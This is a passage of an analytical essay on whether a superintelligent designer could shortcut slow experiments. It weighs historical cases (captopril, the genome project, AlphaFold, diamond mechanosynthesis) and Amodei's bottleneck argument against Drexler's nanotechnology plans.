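Captopril is the best historical evidence for the optimists. Squibb had tested about 2,000 compounds without success, but once its researchers had a model, they needed to test only 60. Theory helped them design a drug that could be taken by mouth as well as one that fit the enzyme. Teprotide, the venom peptide, worked only by injection. Captopril is a fifth of its size and has no ordinary peptide bonds for the body to break, so its designers were not surprised that it worked by mouth.

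A better designer might have reached captopril several years sooner. Crystallographers published the structure of the related enzyme in 1967, the year the project began. The designer would still have needed some facts about ACE, such as that it depends on a metal and how many amino acids it removes, but simple experiments could have supplied those. The long work on snake venom might then have been unnecessary, although it also guided the later design and showed that blocking ACE helped patients.

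The later history of ACE inhibitors gives less support to the view that greater design intelligence would have removed the delays. Squibb launched captopril at doses that were far too high, and Bryan reports that Merck then appears to have made the same mistake with its rival drug, enalapril. Some patients with heart failure had dangerous drops in blood pressure, which put the use of ACE inhibitors for that condition in doubt. In 1987, a trial found that enalapril reduced deaths among patients with severe heart failure by 31% after one year. Chemists could not have learned either the right dose or this benefit from a model of the enzyme's active site. A much better model of the whole body might have helped, but it would have needed data on how sick people respond.

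#### Einstein and the Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares also draw on examples from outside chemistry, such as general relativity. Astronomers first tested the theory on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. Careful thinkers could therefore tell that Einstein was right without waiting for the eclipse, so the test added little. A chemist trying to predict how a new surface will wear out may have no existing observations that settle the question in this way.

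Their other main example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. The project shows that people can greatly speed up slow experiments once they concentrate on the bottleneck. But the researchers needed about 11 years to reach that point, and the whole project took only 13% less time than planned.

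#### Drexler's argument from proteins

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, gave an earlier reason to think that designers could avoid difficult science. Chemists could not then predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to rule out designing new ones. Drexler argued that designers have an easier task because they can limit themselves to proteins that fold predictably. Natural proteins can be harder to predict because evolution preserves any that fold well enough to work.

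A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, designers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Drexler proposed using designed proteins as the first molecular machines, which would then build a second generation from stiffer materials that do not need water.

Drexler was right about proteins. In a 1988 note, he pointed to a newly designed protein, alpha-4, which was at least twice as stable as typical natural proteins of its size. Chemists had made it while the general folding problem was still unsolved. But this first step took about seven years, and nobody had built the second-generation machines by December 2026. In the 1981 paper, Drexler argued that such machines were possible, but he did not claim they would come quickly, and he warned that it would be "foolish to underestimate the time and effort" involved.

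### The case for new measurements

Sceptics usually accept that a superintelligence would learn more from each experiment, but deny that it could do without new ones. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, an online essay, compares nanomachines with electronics. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already measured how each chip behaves. Nobody has made comparable measurements of nanomachine parts, so a designer would have to make the parts, see how they fail and try again.

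#### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons, but a computer could replace the laboratory only in principle, because the exact equations take far too long to solve for anything but very small systems. With one highly accurate approximation, the computing time rises with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so a system ten times as large takes ten million times as long. With density functional theory, a faster method, the same increase in size multiplies the time by roughly a thousand. But its standard versions handle the weak attractions between molecules poorly, and those attractions can determine whether two small parts slide past each other or stick.

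Optimists who replied to the essay argued that a designer needs the computationally intensive calculations only for a few basic parts, and could then treat each part as a unit with known properties, as chip designers do with transistors. Better algorithms could also greatly reduce the computation needed. One reply quotes Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*, which explains how engineers cope with incomplete knowledge by adding safety margins. Aircraft wings, for example, stay on even though nobody can calculate exactly how cracks grow in aluminium.

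Safety margins work well against small errors in a simulation, but they are less useful against an effect the designer left out altogether, such as the loss of yttrium that weakened the platinum–yttrium catalyst. Drexler's own examples also rely on measurement. Engineers look up the strength of a particular steel in a table or pull a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating the strength from physical laws.

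#### The attempt to build with diamond

The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started in the early 2000s, did try to go from simulation to a first step in building with diamond. It aimed to assemble diamond-like structures by pressing atoms into place with a tiny tool. The group simulated a tool that would carry two carbon atoms to a diamond surface and leave them there. The calculations revealed some problems in advance. For example, two loaded tools would bond to each other if they touched. In one set of simulations, the best version of the tool failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five, though it worked reliably in a later simulation.

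Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham took on the experiments in 2008. After ten months, they had only a few blurred images of the diamond surface. Diamond is so hard that touching it can ruin the microscope's tip, which the researchers had to repair on a piece of metal before continuing. They switched to silicon, where they flipped atoms between two positions by mechanical force. They never got far enough to test the simulated tool.

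This is strong evidence that a detailed simulation can leave out the problem that stops a project, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would have been stuck. The collaboration had little money and only one experimental team, and a designer who knew more about microscopes might have started with silicon. That would have saved ten months but still left the designer a long way from a machine that builds things.

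#### What does AlphaFold show?

Yudkowsky replied that the essay's style of argument had failed before. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence was unlikely to solve protein folding. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program far short of superintelligence, later learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. He considered this harder than designing a few special proteins that fold predictably.

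AlphaFold shows that sceptics can badly underestimate what a program can learn from existing data. But it had a very large set of protein structures to learn from, which crystallographers and others had spent decades determining by experiment. No similar collection exists for diamond-like machine parts. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that AlphaFold's predictions are still uncertain for some parts of proteins, and the essay's author added that knowing a protein's shape doesn't fully explain what it does. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence about designing with proteins, but much weaker evidence about designing with materials that nobody has measured.

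### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these two. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, which Amodei calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and a scientist with too little data may gain little from more intelligence. Amodei lists five things that could limit progress:

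- experiments, animals and machines work at their own speed;
- the necessary data may not exist;
- some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict;
- laws and people's habits can prevent or slow a change;
- physical laws set absolute limits.

Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a larger accelerator. Einstein, by contrast, already had the observations of Mercury.

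Amodei still expects AI to speed up the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. One reason is that researchers could have made some discoveries much earlier. They had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Similarly, much of what Rothemund needed for DNA origami existed years before he had the idea. But Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

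The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says, and applies to the rate of discovery, so products may not arrive ten times as fast. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so better drugs would need less testing. Imatinib's quick approval supports this. Zasocitinib supports it less well, because it needed large trials despite its obvious benefit.

Amodei also thinks that regulators should arguably have approved the Covid-19 mRNA vaccines in about two months. The slides *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (Watson, 2020) show that Moderna took 63 days to get from the final sequence to the first volunteer's injection. If the two months start with the design, approval would have come before there were any results from people. If they start with the trials, regulators would have had to accept much less evidence than they did. That might have been reasonable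 in a pandemic, but it would have saved time by accepting more risk rather than by improving the design.

A commenter on the essay, in the discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that we can't confidently rule out ways to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks, and that Amodei neglects AIs that become vastly more powerful than human researchers. The first objection is fair, and Amodei agrees that intelligence will find ways around many limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. But being unable to rule out a shortcut is not evidence that one exists, and new methods also take time to build and check.

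### Does the history apply to nanotechnology?

The slowest tests in the historical cases might not apply to a nanomachine. Human trials were a major cause of delay for most of the drugs and vaccines, and perovskite panels have to last for decades outdoors. A machine that builds other molecular machines would not need to be safe to swallow, and it would need to work only long enough to make a better version of itself.

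Wear might also show up quickly. Drexler notes that a fast enzyme completes a reaction in about a millionth of a second. A machine working at that speed would complete 86 billion cycles a day, so its builders could see within days whether repeated use damaged it. Slow chemical damage could still take longer to appear. The best chemically fuelled motors so far are also much slower than the enzyme, needing minutes for a single turn.

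Accuracy may be a harder requirement than lifetime. If each step in building a machine goes wrong with probability e, the chance that all N steps go right is:

(1 − e)ᴺ

If building the machine takes a million steps and one step in a million goes wrong, about 37% of the machines will have no errors. At one error per thousand steps, practically none will be free of errors. Drexler proposes inspecting each step and rejecting the faulty ones. The remaining error rate is then roughly the original rate multiplied by the share of errors that the inspection misses. If one step in a thousand goes wrong and the inspection misses one error in ten thousand, only one step in ten million stays wrong, and about 90% of the machines have no errors. Designers could also include spare parts so that a few errors would not matter.

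But inspection requires a tool that can detect a misplaced atom quickly and reliably, and Moriarty's group struggled even to get a clear picture of a diamond surface. Many of the historical projects could start with existing methods or facilities. Squibb's chemists already knew how to make peptides, and Moderna already had a factory. A nanotechnology project might avoid the long tests at the end but have to spend years developing tools at the beginning.

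People disagree about why the tools don't exist yet. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, argues in *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* that the timetable depends heavily on where researchers put their effort. If so, a superintelligence directing the work could make up for decades of neglect. *Nanotechnology* (1995), a web notebook whose author once shared Drexler's expectations, says in a July 2026 update that molecular technology has kept improving but has not followed Drexler's plan. It denies that this is because people were too stupid or conservative. Even researchers whom Drexler inspired ended up with wetter, messier chemistry. Their choices suggest that rigid machines are harder to build than the alternatives, but don't show how hard such machines would be for a much better designer.

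The history may therefore apply differently to the two stages of Drexler's plan. The first stage can use proteins, which designers can already predict fairly well, make from custom DNA and test within days. This stage resembles the work on Kemp enzymes, where better design replaced years of laboratory evolution. But the sceptical essay argues that getting such machines to communicate and act together would take much more research. The second stage, which uses stiff parts to place individual atoms, lacks the data and tools that made the fastest projects possible. A superintelligence might use protein machines to gather that data and build those tools, but no past project shows how long that would take.
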